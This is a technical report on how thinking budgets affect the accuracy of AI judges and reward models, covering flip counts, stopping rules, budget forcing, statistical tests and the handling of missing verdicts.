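# Limiting and Adapting the Reasoning of AI Judges So That Longer Thinking Does Not Spoil Their Verdicts

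## What a thinking budget is and how longer reasoning can spoil a verdict

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another language model. It may decide whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or what score an answer should get. Human evaluation is slow and costly, so researchers now give much of this work to judges, to score models on benchmarks and to supply the reward signal for training new ones. "Reward model" is the usual term for a judge built for training. In this report, "judge" includes reward models that write out their reasoning before they decide.

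Most newer AI judges can reason at length before deciding. This makes them more expensive to run, but often more accurate. On some items, however, a few thousand words of reasoning lead a judge to the wrong verdict when it would have decided correctly after a few words.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same open models as judges with reasoning mode on and off. One of their items is a competition mathematics problem that requires counting how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50.

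The prompt begins with the judge's instructions, which are to be impartial and pick the assistant that answers the question better. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must give a final verdict of A or B in double brackets. The question and the two answers follow. Both answers work step by step. Assistant A gets the count right, but Assistant B undercounts the factors of 7 in 49, which has two.

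With reasoning off, the judge wrote a short explanation and chose B, whose justifications it rated more detailed and convincing "despite an error" in the count. With reasoning on, it counted the factors of 7 itself and got 8, seven from the multiples of 7 up to 50 and one extra from 49. It chose A, which is also the benchmark's answer.

The text that a model generates before it commits itself is the reasoning trace, and the final decision is the verdict. The answer key against which researchers check the verdict is the label. Some labels come from people. Others come from a program, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one. Judge accuracy is the share of items on which verdict and label match:

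$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = l_i]$$

Here $v_i$ is the verdict on item $i$, $l_i$ is its label, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With two answers and no ties, random guessing scores 50% on average.

### Budgets, effort settings and benchmarks

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. A thinking budget is the limit on the tokens a judge may spend on its reasoning trace. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether a solution was correct, using two limits. With 10 tokens, the judge can return little more than the single word the prompt asks for, which the paper calls a quick verdict. With 8,192 tokens, it reasons step by step first and gives a reasoned verdict. The line between the two is less sharp elsewhere, since the "non-reasoning"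 judge in the factor-of-7 comparison still wrote a few sentences.

Commercial models often offer an effort setting (low, medium, high) instead of an exact token budget. The amount of reasoning at each setting varies by model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens by default and about 10,400 at high. Claude Opus 4.7 did not accept a manual budget and set the length of its reasoning itself.

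Three benchmarks are common in this field, and in all of them the judge has to choose one answer over another. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in chat, safety, mathematics and coding. RM-Bench covers similar subjects but concentrates on small differences in content and on whether a polished style misleads the judge. JudgeBench has 620 pairs on contest programming, competition mathematics, reasoning and college-level knowledge, where one answer is objectively right. JudgeBench is the hardest of the three. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scores only about 64% on it, while scores on RewardBench are already close to the ceiling. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score is a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

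### Why reasoning should help

As the factor-of-7 item shows, reasoning helps mainly because a judge that checks the steps can find an error it would miss if it went by how fluent the answer looked. Reasoning also lets the judge go through its criteria one by one. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for study notes on the history of the United States. One answer repeats that the history was long and "tumultuous", and the other lists fourteen dated events. In its trace, the judge takes each answer in turn, finds the first vague and repetitive, and credits the second with accurate and relevant dates. Calculation can't settle such a comparison, but the trace keeps the judge focused on what the user asked for.

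Reasoning can make a judge much more accurate. In evaluations by Zhang and colleagues, switching it on raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% but used roughly six times as many tokens. It helped most in mathematics and coding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that prompting tricks did not close the gap between judges without reasoning and those with it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested the effect more cleanly by running exactly the same prompt on clinical notes with no reasoning effort and with high effort. The score on 151 held-out pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669 with high effort.

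Explaining their reasoning before the verdict helps some judges more than others. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers told judges to give the verdict without an explanation. On the harder comparisons, the weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Anyone running a judge therefore needs to test whether a result from another model holds for their own.

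### Three ways it can hurt

A long trace can introduce criteria that are irrelevant to the item, as Zhang and colleagues found among their failure cases. The standard prompt probably encourages this because it lists creativity and depth alongside accuracy, and a judge with thousands of tokens available can write about each even when accuracy alone should decide.

The judge can also follow the flawed argument of the answer it is meant to check, as Laddha and colleagues observed when small judges reasoned about students' mathematics. In a related test, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) varied what the judge saw rather than how long it thought, comparing judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. Plausible steps made wrong answers easier to accept. On one dataset, a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 63.8% of answers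 shown alone and 93.6% of those shown with their reasoning, and its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

Finally, more reasoning can lead the judge to reverse a sound initial judgment. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had models review their own first verdicts, and the results got worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt. However, the stronger models lost only about 0.01 on F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), and a second call to the model isn't quite the same as a longer trace. In an experiment closer to the budget question, Laddha and colleagues told judges to be strict. At 8,192 tokens, this instruction cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the judge second-guessed correct answers. At 10 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The larger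 Phi-4 lost no accuracy at either budget.

There is more evidence of self-doubt in models that solve problems than in models that judge. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) let one solver reason without a limit and searched its 312 long solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". These appeared in 71% of the solutions, which were 12% less accurate than the rest. This suggests that stopping earlier might have helped, but the correlation alone does not show it, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. Thinking can also go wrong in other ways. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorted the errors that solvers made only with thinking switched on and found several causes, including over-analysis, misapplied rules and invented facts.

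### Waste and degradation

Saying that a judge "overthinks" may mean that it spent thousands of tokens and returned the verdict it would have given anyway, or that it had a correct verdict and lost it. The literature often does not distinguish the two. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, uses "overthinking" for both verbose traces and falling performance in the same passage. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it by length, as tokens that bring little or no gain. *Know When to Stop* (2026) argues that length alone reveals little about what the model was doing, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reserves the term "harmful overthinking" for continued reasoning that affects correctness. The last three papers study solvers rather than judges.

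The two complaints about longer reasoning need separate names for judges as well. Tokens that don't help the verdict are "waste", while only the loss of a correct verdict is "degradation". The term "overthinking" is best kept for reasoning that continues past the point where it improves the expected verdict.

Extra reasoning can raise the cost of judging without improving the verdicts. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from default to high effort left its agreement with the reference grades at 0.840 but raised the bill for 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) similarly reports 96.5% accuracy at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. But the extra tokens did help GPT-OSS-120B in the first paper, where its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest.

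An average can stay flat while some verdicts get worse. Ten of Gemini's 200 pass-or-fail decisions changed at high effort, but the average did not, because about five correct verdicts became wrong and about five wrong ones became right. An operator who looks only at the 0.840 average would see a cost problem and miss the lost verdicts, so measurement has to count changes in both directions.

Sometimes the loss is visible even in the averages. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained pairs of judges, each pair with the same base model and the same data. One judge in each pair was trained to reason before giving its verdict, and the other to give its verdict directly. The table gives their accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

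| Judge size | Category | Direct verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| 7B | Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| 32B | Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| 32B | Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| 32B | Chat Hard | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Reasoning raised the overall score at both sizes, but the smaller judge lost almost five points on safety and the larger one lost four on difficult chat comparisons. Because the losses fell in different categories, they don't establish that safety items, for example, should never get reasoning. These are also separately trained models. The table shows that reasoning judges can do worse on a class of items, but not whether a judge ever reached the right verdict partway through a trace and then changed it to the wrong one.

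Rewarding length for its own sake also seems to be a bad idea. When Chen and colleagues added a small training bonus for traces longer than 120 tokens, their judge's F1 against human labels fell from 75.05 to 71.34, although its raw agreement rate did not change.

### Five controls and when each one acts

The same controls address both wasteful and harmful reasoning, because cutting a trace short saves tokens in either case. If the extra reasoning is only wasteful, a good limit lowers the cost without changing accuracy. If it turns correct verdicts into wrong ones, a good limit can also raise accuracy. In both cases, the limit may cut off reasoning that would have corrected a wrong verdict, as it would have on the factor-of-7 item.

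A router acts first, before any verdict exists: it is a trained model that reads the item and chooses quick or reasoned judging.

A fixed budget is a token limit that the operator sets in advance. It ends the judge's reasoning when the trace reaches the limit, even if the argument is unfinished.

A stopping rule checks the reasoning as it proceeds and ends the trace when a condition is met, for instance when the provisional verdict (the one the judge gives if interrupted and asked to decide) has stopped changing. Researchers have tried many of these rules only on solvers, so their results suggest rules to test on a judge but don't show that those rules will work there.

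After a judge gives a quick verdict, a confidence gate accepts it if the judge is confident and triggers more reasoning if not. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) measures confidence by running the judge five times in parallel and comparing the level of agreement among the runs to a threshold of 0.8.

Voting acts last, once several short runs have each returned a verdict, and takes the verdict that most of them share.

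## Measuring whether longer reasoning helps or harms a judge

Each of these controls can prevent mistakes but also block corrections, so an operator first needs to know how often mistakes and corrections occur on their own items. A harmful flip is a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one as reasoning continues, and a corrective flip is the reverse. Most published flip counts come from solvers or tool-using agents, but flips can be counted the same way for a judge.

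### From labelled items to flip counts

The operator starts with items that resemble the judge's real work and have labels the operator trusts, since a wrong label makes a corrective flip look harmful. Each item also needs a domain, such as mathematics or safety, and a difficulty. To grade difficulty, the operator can run a separate batch of quick verdicts and call an item hard if those verdicts are often wrong. If the operator instead graded difficulty by the same quick verdict later used to count flips, every "hard" item would start out wrong and only corrective flips could happen there, which would bias the result.

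The operator then needs verdicts at different lengths. One way to get them is to run the judge separately at several budgets, such as no reasoning, 1,000 tokens and 8,000 tokens. This shows how the judge would behave at each setting in service, but the verdicts may differ only because the model happened to sample different words. The other way is to let the judge write one long trace and collect provisional verdicts along the way, which shows where in the trace the decision changed. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) used this method with solvers, closing the reasoning in a side branch every 512 tokens and prompting for an answer while the original trace continued unchanged.

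Everything else should stay fixed, including the prompt and the order of the two answers. If the order varied, a judge that favours the first answer would change some verdicts for reasons unrelated to length. The interval between provisional verdicts should also stay fixed, because it can affect how many flips are found. Among 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 5 that were correct early and wrong at the end when they checked every 512 tokens, and 7 when they checked every 256.

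Items that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy between two budgets. With $C$ corrective flips, $H$ harmful flips and $N$ items:

$$\text{Accuracy}_{\text{long}} - \text{Accuracy}_{\text{short}} = \frac{C - H}{N}$$

Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 quick verdicts right. After reasoning, it corrects 90 of the wrong verdicts but changes 50 of the right ones to wrong, so it ends with 840 right, or 84.0%.

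Stopping the judge earlier can make it less accurate even if this prevents most of the harmful flips. Suppose a stopping rule prevents 60% of the 50 harmful flips but also blocks 40% of the 90 corrective ones. That leaves 20 harmful flips and 54 corrective ones, and 800 + 54 − 20 = 834 correct verdicts, or 83.4%. Because the rule prevents 30 harmful flips but blocks 36 corrective ones, the judge is less accurate than if it had been allowed to finish, though the rule may still be worth using for the tokens it saves. In general, a rule that prevents a share $h$ of the $H$ harmful flips and blocks a share $c$ of the $C$ corrective ones raises accuracy only if $hH > cC$. Here, a rule that prevents 60% of the harmful flips has to block less than a third of the corrective ones.

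The totals can also hide opposite effects in different groups. The same 1,000 items might divide like this:

| Items | Number | Quick verdicts right | Corrective flips | Harmful flips | Reasoned verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 660 | 15 | 30 | 645 |
| Hard | 300 | 140 | 75 | 20 | 195 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 50 | 840 |

In this version, reasoning lowers accuracy by about 2 points on the easy items and raises it by about 18 on the hard ones. Using quick verdicts for the easy items and reasoning only on the hard ones would give 855 correct verdicts. To do this, the operator needs a way to tell the two groups apart without the labels, such as by domain.

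### A flip count from competition mathematics

*When More Thinking Hurts* studied problem solving rather than judging, and counted a flip whenever an answer changed between correct and incorrect from one reasoning budget to the next. It tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. The researchers used budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at the limit and adds the word "Wait" if the model tries to finish early.

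The average gain from another 500 tokens shrank as the budget grew, and eventually turned negative:

| Budget range (tokens) | R1-32B, points per extra 500 tokens | s1-32B, points per extra 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| 2,000–4,000 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 4,000–6,000 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| 6,000–8,000 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 8,000–12,000 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 12,000–16,000 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9%. The early gains are large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for the late loss is weaker. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, which is hard to reconcile with one deterministic answer per problem. The drop also averages about −0.1 points per step over eight steps, not the −0.3 in the table.

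A bigger problem is that the flip counts contradict the accuracy figures. The paper reports that harmful flips begin to outnumber corrective ones at about 7,000 tokens, well before accuracy peaks. Both can't be true of the same set of answers, because accuracy falls whenever harmful flips outnumber corrective ones. According to the paper, R1-32B had 43 corrective and 61 harmful flips between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 problems, this would cut accuracy by 30 points, but the accuracy figures show a gain of 1.1. The 7,000-token crossover is therefore unreliable. Comparing net flips with the change in accuracy takes a minute and is worth doing for any flip count.

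The point at which longer reasoning stops helping differs between easy and hard problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, accuracy on the two easiest levels peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest level benefited up to about 8,000. This is probably because a solver gets most easy problems right early, so later flips have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

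The researchers also read 80 of the harmful flips. In 54 of them, the solver explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had concluded that it overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake applying it. In the remaining 10, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. Reading a judge's harmful flips in the same way would show whether they come from reconsidering correct verdicts or from repetitive, aimless text.

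### Separating a real loss from chance

A judge can change its verdict between two runs at exactly the same budget. Suppose an item's verdict is correct with probability $p_s$ at the short budget and $p_l$ at the long one, and the runs are independent. Then, for one run at each budget:

$$P(\text{harmful flip}) = p_s(1 - p_l), \qquad P(\text{corrective flip}) = (1 - p_s)\,p_l$$

The probability of a corrective flip minus the probability of a harmful flip is $p_l - p_s$, the difference between the judge's chances of being correct on an item with the longer and shorter budgets. This is the real effect of the longer budget on that item. If both probabilities are 0.9, the longer budget has no effect, but 1,000 such items would still produce about 90 harmful flips and 90 corrective ones. An operator who ran each budget once might blame the longer reasoning for the harmful flips.

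An evaluator can control for random variation by running the judge several times at each reasoning budget and counting how often its verdict flips between runs at the same budget. Only flips between budgets beyond that baseline are evidence that reasoning length affects the verdict. Four runs per item can estimate the probability of a verdict only in steps of 25 percentage points, so the counts are more reliable for a whole domain than for any one item.

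Research on agents shows that random variation is easy to mistake for harm from longer reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort gained 5 tasks and lost 8. Another model, Inkling, solved a net 16 more graduate science questions at medium effort than at low, but missed 5 that it had solved at low effort. A user would have seen these losses, but each Terminal-Bench task ran only once per setting, and on a different set of 113 software tasks with four runs each, Sun and colleagues found reversals at rates comparable to chance. They therefore call the losses observed reversals and don't claim that higher effort made the model worse at those tasks.

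The four-run analysis counts a task as lost only if at least one run passed at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. This is stricter than comparing single runs, but chance alone can still make a task look lost. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time will pass at least once in four tries with probability 0.59 and fail all four with probability 0.41, so it would appear to lose the task in about 24% of comparisons between two identical settings.

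The McNemar test works well for measuring the net effect because it uses only the items whose correctness changed. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each change were equally likely to go either way. Thirteen changes split 8 to 5 are unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.58, while the 90-to-50 split in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.001. At high effort, about five of Gemini's proof gradings changed in each direction, which is what random disagreement would produce. The test can't identify which changes longer reasoning caused, so the repeated runs are still needed.

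### Expected drift within a trace

Zhou and colleagues apply the same distinction inside a single trace. They define the "commitment", $\pi_t$, as the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it were stopped at step $t$. For a judge, this is the probability that the provisional verdict is correct. They define the "verdict", $\Phi_t$, as the probability at step $t$ that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. "Final forecast" is a less confusing name, since "verdict" normally means the decision itself.

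Each change in the commitment has two parts:

$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = b_t + \eta_t$$

The drift $b_t$ is the expected change, given the trace so far. The surprise $\eta_t$ is the rest of the change, and it averages zero. Suppose a provisional verdict has a 0.8 chance of being correct. If the next step is equally likely to move that chance to 0.9 or 0.7, there is surprise but no drift. If the next step is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.8 or lower it to 0.6, the drift is −0.1, so continuing is expected to do harm.

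The final forecast has no drift at all. If anyone could predict that a sound forecast would fall at the next step, it should already be lower. A steady forecast therefore doesn't show that continuing is harmless. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If an immediate answer would have a 75% chance of being correct in the first trace but only 25% in the second, the first should stop and the second should continue. What matters is the gap between the two quantities, which equals the drift still to come with its sign reversed:

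$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s\Big]$$

To estimate the gap, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in reasoning traces where a 1.5-billion-parameter solver had a correct answer to a MATH-500 problem. They chose the points without looking at how the traces ended, and sampled four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

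The losses were uneven. Twelve of the points came from traces that had originally ended wrong, and new continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for all the other points. This suggests that the solver tends to abandon the right answer on a few particular problems, rather than being equally likely to lose it on any problem. Testing this requires new continuations, because a group chosen for its bad outcomes will look bad in the original data even if chance was the only cause.

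The 3.6 points measure only harm, because an answer that starts out correct can't improve. The same experiment on a judge should also start from wrong provisional verdicts and count how often further reasoning corrects them. A wrong provisional verdict may also be temporary. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer into the reasoning at 90 places, an answer forced immediately afterwards was correct only 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue, the solver ended up correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion. A flip count should therefore record the final verdict as well as the changes along the way.

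### Traces that end at different times

Accuracy often appears to fall with length because easy items finish early. Suppose three of four running traces have the right provisional answer. After two of the correct ones finish, one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among running traces has dropped from 75% to 50% even though no answer has changed.

Zhou and colleagues split such a drop into a change in the answers and a change in which traces remain. Let $S$ be the traces still running at budget $T$, $S'$ those still running at a later budget $T'$, and $A_T(S)$ the accuracy of the group $S$ at budget $T$:

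$$A_{T'}(S') - A_T(S) = \underbrace{A_{T'}(S') - A_T(S')}_{\text{same traces, later}} + \underbrace{A_T(S') - A_T(S)}_{\text{different traces}}$$

For the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but easier traces finished and left the group, which lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points. Answers improved in all eleven configurations the researchers tried, although the interval for the longest budget included zero.

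To show that budget forcing had not caused the decline in accuracy, *When More Thinking Hurts* also reports results for traces that ran long naturally. Accuracy was 54.2% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% at 12,000 to 16,000, but the longer traces may have come from harder problems. The main experiment avoids this fault by testing every problem at every budget, but it does so by forcing the solver to continue after it has tried to stop. A judge with an ordinary maximum budget is rarely made to do this, so its operator should measure it without forced continuation.

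Comparing effort settings needs similar care, because a low-effort trace may be complete when a high-effort one has barely begun. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared solvers on the same questions at matched lengths, with three runs of each question. They let OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort trace at the same number of tokens. The lower settings scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher.

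Most of the lower settings' advantage at 512 tokens came from pairs in which the low-effort or medium-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero. High effort could still be more accurate once allowed to finish. A lower setting is better under a tight deadline, but this doesn't mean that each token of its reasoning is better. An operator choosing a setting for everyday use should compare complete runs, and use the matched-length comparison for deadlines and caps.

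The matched comparison can also detect a real improvement in unfinished reasoning. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. On 500 questions across many subjects, this raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the gain was still 2.7 points. Another prompt, which stated a token limit, shortened the reasoning by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same length.

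Unfinished traces should be counted separately. In an early test, Zhou and colleagues continued 12 solver traces that had reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. Of the 192 new continuations, 16% ended correctly and 76% ran out of tokens without giving any answer. A script that scores a missing verdict as wrong would report these unfinished continuations as harmful flips. The operator should record whether the judge finished, gave a verdict only when cut off, or gave none. A missing verdict is little evidence of whether the judge abandoned a correct one, and the remedy is a larger token budget or a better way of asking for the decision.

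### Why oracle stopping is only an upper bound

Researchers often estimate what early stopping could achieve by using oracle stopping, which picks the best stopping point for each trace after checking the labels. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) interrupted a 4-billion-parameter solver at every sentence boundary and counted a problem as solved if any of the resulting answers was correct. Oracle stopping raised average accuracy by 8% and cut reasoning tokens by 72%.

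No usable rule can beat that figure on the same traces and stopping points. If $c_t$ is 1 when the answer at point $t$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the point a rule chooses, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_S] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_t c_t\big]$$

In practice, a stopping rule will do worse than the oracle because it can't use the label. Two traces may be indistinguishable under the rule even though one has just reached the right answer and the other a wrong one. The rule must then stop both or continue both, while the oracle stops the first and lets the second continue. In the worked example, an oracle choosing between the quick and the reasoned verdict would score 89.0%, keeping all 90 corrections and avoiding all 50 losses.

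The shortfall can be large. On the AIME problems, oracle stopping recovered 61% of the solver's failures. When Song and colleagues applied a usable rule to the same model, its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76.2% to 62.8%. Its average across six mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 83.7% to 79.7%, though on tool-use tasks it rose from 84.3% to 86.6%. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller potential gain. Their oracle, which could stop only at 512-token checkpoints, improved two solvers by 1.8 and 2.5 points, or two extra correct answers out of 110 and two out of 80. None of the usable rules they tried raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

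Part of an oracle's score is luck, and more stopping points mean more chances to be lucky. The score is especially misleading for a judge that chooses between A and B, because if its provisional verdict changes even once, the trace contains both possible verdicts and the oracle always picks the right one. A judge that tossed a coin at each of ten stopping points would be right at least once on 99.9% of items, so its oracle score would be nearly perfect. A large oracle gain may therefore only mean that the judge often changes its verdict, but a small gain is good evidence that stopping earlier won't make the judge much more accurate.

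## Imposing a token limit and still getting a valid verdict

A limit on reasoning can fail because the judge exceeds it or runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Which failure to guard against depends on how the limit works, and the available methods depend on the operator's access to the model.

### What each kind of limit can enforce

| Method | Access it needs | How strictly it binds |
|---|---|---|
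| Instruction in the prompt | Any model | Weakly, since the judge can overrun it |
| Effort setting | A provider that offers one | Changes the usual length but doesn't cap a single trace |
| Hard cut-off | A maximum output length, which most providers offer | Exactly, but can leave no verdict |
| Forced end of reasoning, then a request for the verdict | Control over the text the model continues, or a visible trace to send back in a second call | Exactly, apart from the few tokens of the verdict |
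| Length penalty in training | The model's weights, labelled data and computing power | Shortens typical traces but doesn't cap any of them |

The easiest way to limit reasoning is to state the limit in the prompt. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, told a 4-billion-parameter model to think briefly because its thinking was "limited to N tokens", where N was the actual limit. With a stated limit of 512, the model finished within it on only 104 of 231 items. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 barely changed the median length of finished traces on the simpler items, which stayed at about 390 tokens for easy items and 470 to 510 for standard ones. Carlon and colleagues also found that stating a limit shortened reasoning only modestly. An instruction may shorten the reasoning, but something else has to enforce the limit.

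On many hosted models, the effort setting is now the main control. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 always think, and a request to turn thinking off returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 let the user turn thinking off but reject a manual token budget, while the older Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 require one, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. In adaptive mode, the model chooses how much to reason on each request. At high effort, the default, Claude almost always thinks, but at lower settings it may skip thinking on simpler problems, according to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide. Google made a similar change with Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a "thinking level", and Vercel warns that setting an exact token budget, as users did with Gemini 2.5, may cause unexpected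 performance on the newer models.

Some hosted judges therefore can't give a true quick verdict, and a low effort setting is the nearest substitute. The rules differ even within one model family, so an operator should check the current documentation for the exact version and log how many tokens each verdict used.

### What happens when the limit cuts a trace

Suppose a judge is comparing the two factor-of-7 answers and reaches its token limit after counting the seven multiples of 7 but before noticing the extra factor in 49. With a plain cut-off, the output stops mid-sentence. The parser, a script that looks for A or B in double brackets, finds neither, so the item has no verdict.

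Forcing a verdict produces the missing output but leaves the reasoning unfinished. The judge's running count is 7, which matches Assistant B's undercount. If the program forces a decision at this point, the judge will probably choose B and be wrong, although another hundred tokens might have led it to A.

The usual way to force a verdict is budget forcing, which can shorten a trace as well as extend it:

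1. The program counts tokens as the model reasons and stops it at the limit.
2. The program adds the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, so that whatever follows belongs to the answer.
3. The program writes the opening words of the answer. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, used "Final Answer:" with solvers.
4. The model completes the answer in a few tokens.

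A request for the answer isn't always enough. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, observed a small mathematics solver that sometimes kept correcting itself after the request and ran out of tokens again. Li and Wagle prevented this by not letting the model write anything more. They added "Best answer: [" after the closed reasoning and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option's number. For a judge choosing between A and B, the equivalent is:

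$$P(A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of A and B as the next token. One is nearly always larger, so every item gets a valid verdict. The method needs token probabilities, which open models provide but many hosted ones don't.

If a provider doesn't let the user continue the model's own text, a second call can do the same job. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, sent unfinished reasoning back to five hosted solvers in a new request, with thinking switched off and at most 48 tokens for the reply. This works only if the provider shows the reasoning, and the second call costs extra because the model has to read all of that reasoning again.

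A verdict forced too early can be worse than one given with thinking turned off. With about 700 tokens per problem on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, Ma and colleagues' solver scored 28.9% when it thought until the limit and 51.3% when given an empty thinking block. With the empty block, the solver still reasoned by writing out a solution before its answer, but it used its tokens on a solution it could finish rather than on a search that the limit interrupted. An operator testing a tight cap on a judge should compare the capped verdicts with short, explained verdicts given with thinking off.

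### Why missing verdicts need their own count

Missing verdicts can distort accuracy figures as well as flip counts. Suppose a judge with capped reasoning gives verdicts on 700 of 1,000 items and gets 630 right. With thinking off, it gives a verdict on every item and gets 800 right. If the script scores missing verdicts as wrong, reasoning appears to lower accuracy by 17 percentage points, from 80% to 63%.

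Splitting the items by which setup produced a verdict tells a different story:

| Items | Number | Right with capped reasoning | Right with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both setups gave a verdict | 700 | 630 | 620 |
| Only the judge with thinking off gave a verdict | 300 | 0 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 630 | 800 |

Where both setups gave a verdict, reasoning did slightly better. The entire loss comes from the 300 missing verdicts. Leaving those items out and reporting 630 out of 700, or 90%, would overstate the reasoning judge's accuracy, because the items a judge finishes within a cap are usually easier.

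*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) applied this split to models answering benchmark questions. Turning thinking off beat capping it in 7 of 12 combinations of model and question set, mainly because it produced readable answers where the cap had left none. The study began with an automated search for better settings around a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The search found an apparent improvement in calling the model again without thinking whenever the first call had used nearly all its tokens. An audit then showed that the original setup had produced no readable answer on any of 556 items. The retry had repaired the output, and turning thinking off from the start did about as well with less than half the tokens.

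A judge can return valid verdicts at a high rate and still judge poorly. Xu and Chen's search also raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 34 points, but only to about 54%, which a program could match by always giving the same answer. On one yes-or-no task, the improved setups answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. A judge's forced verdicts could similarly drift towards whichever answer comes first. An operator should compare the accuracy of forced verdicts with that of always choosing the first answer, and check whether the first answer wins more often among forced verdicts than among finished ones.

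### Forced decisions at budgets from 32 to 4,096 tokens

Li and Wagle's experiment shows how much a token cap hurts performance when every item gets a valid answer. They used Qwen3.5-4B as a decision model, which returns a probability for each option on a fixed list. The 231 test items came from JevBench, a benchmark of such decisions in three formats: choosing an option, answering yes or no, and giving a grade. These decisions resemble a judge's, but most don't involve evaluating another model's output.

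The probability comparison described above determined the decision, whether or not the model had finished thinking. "Gained" and "lost" compare each budget with the same model without thinking.

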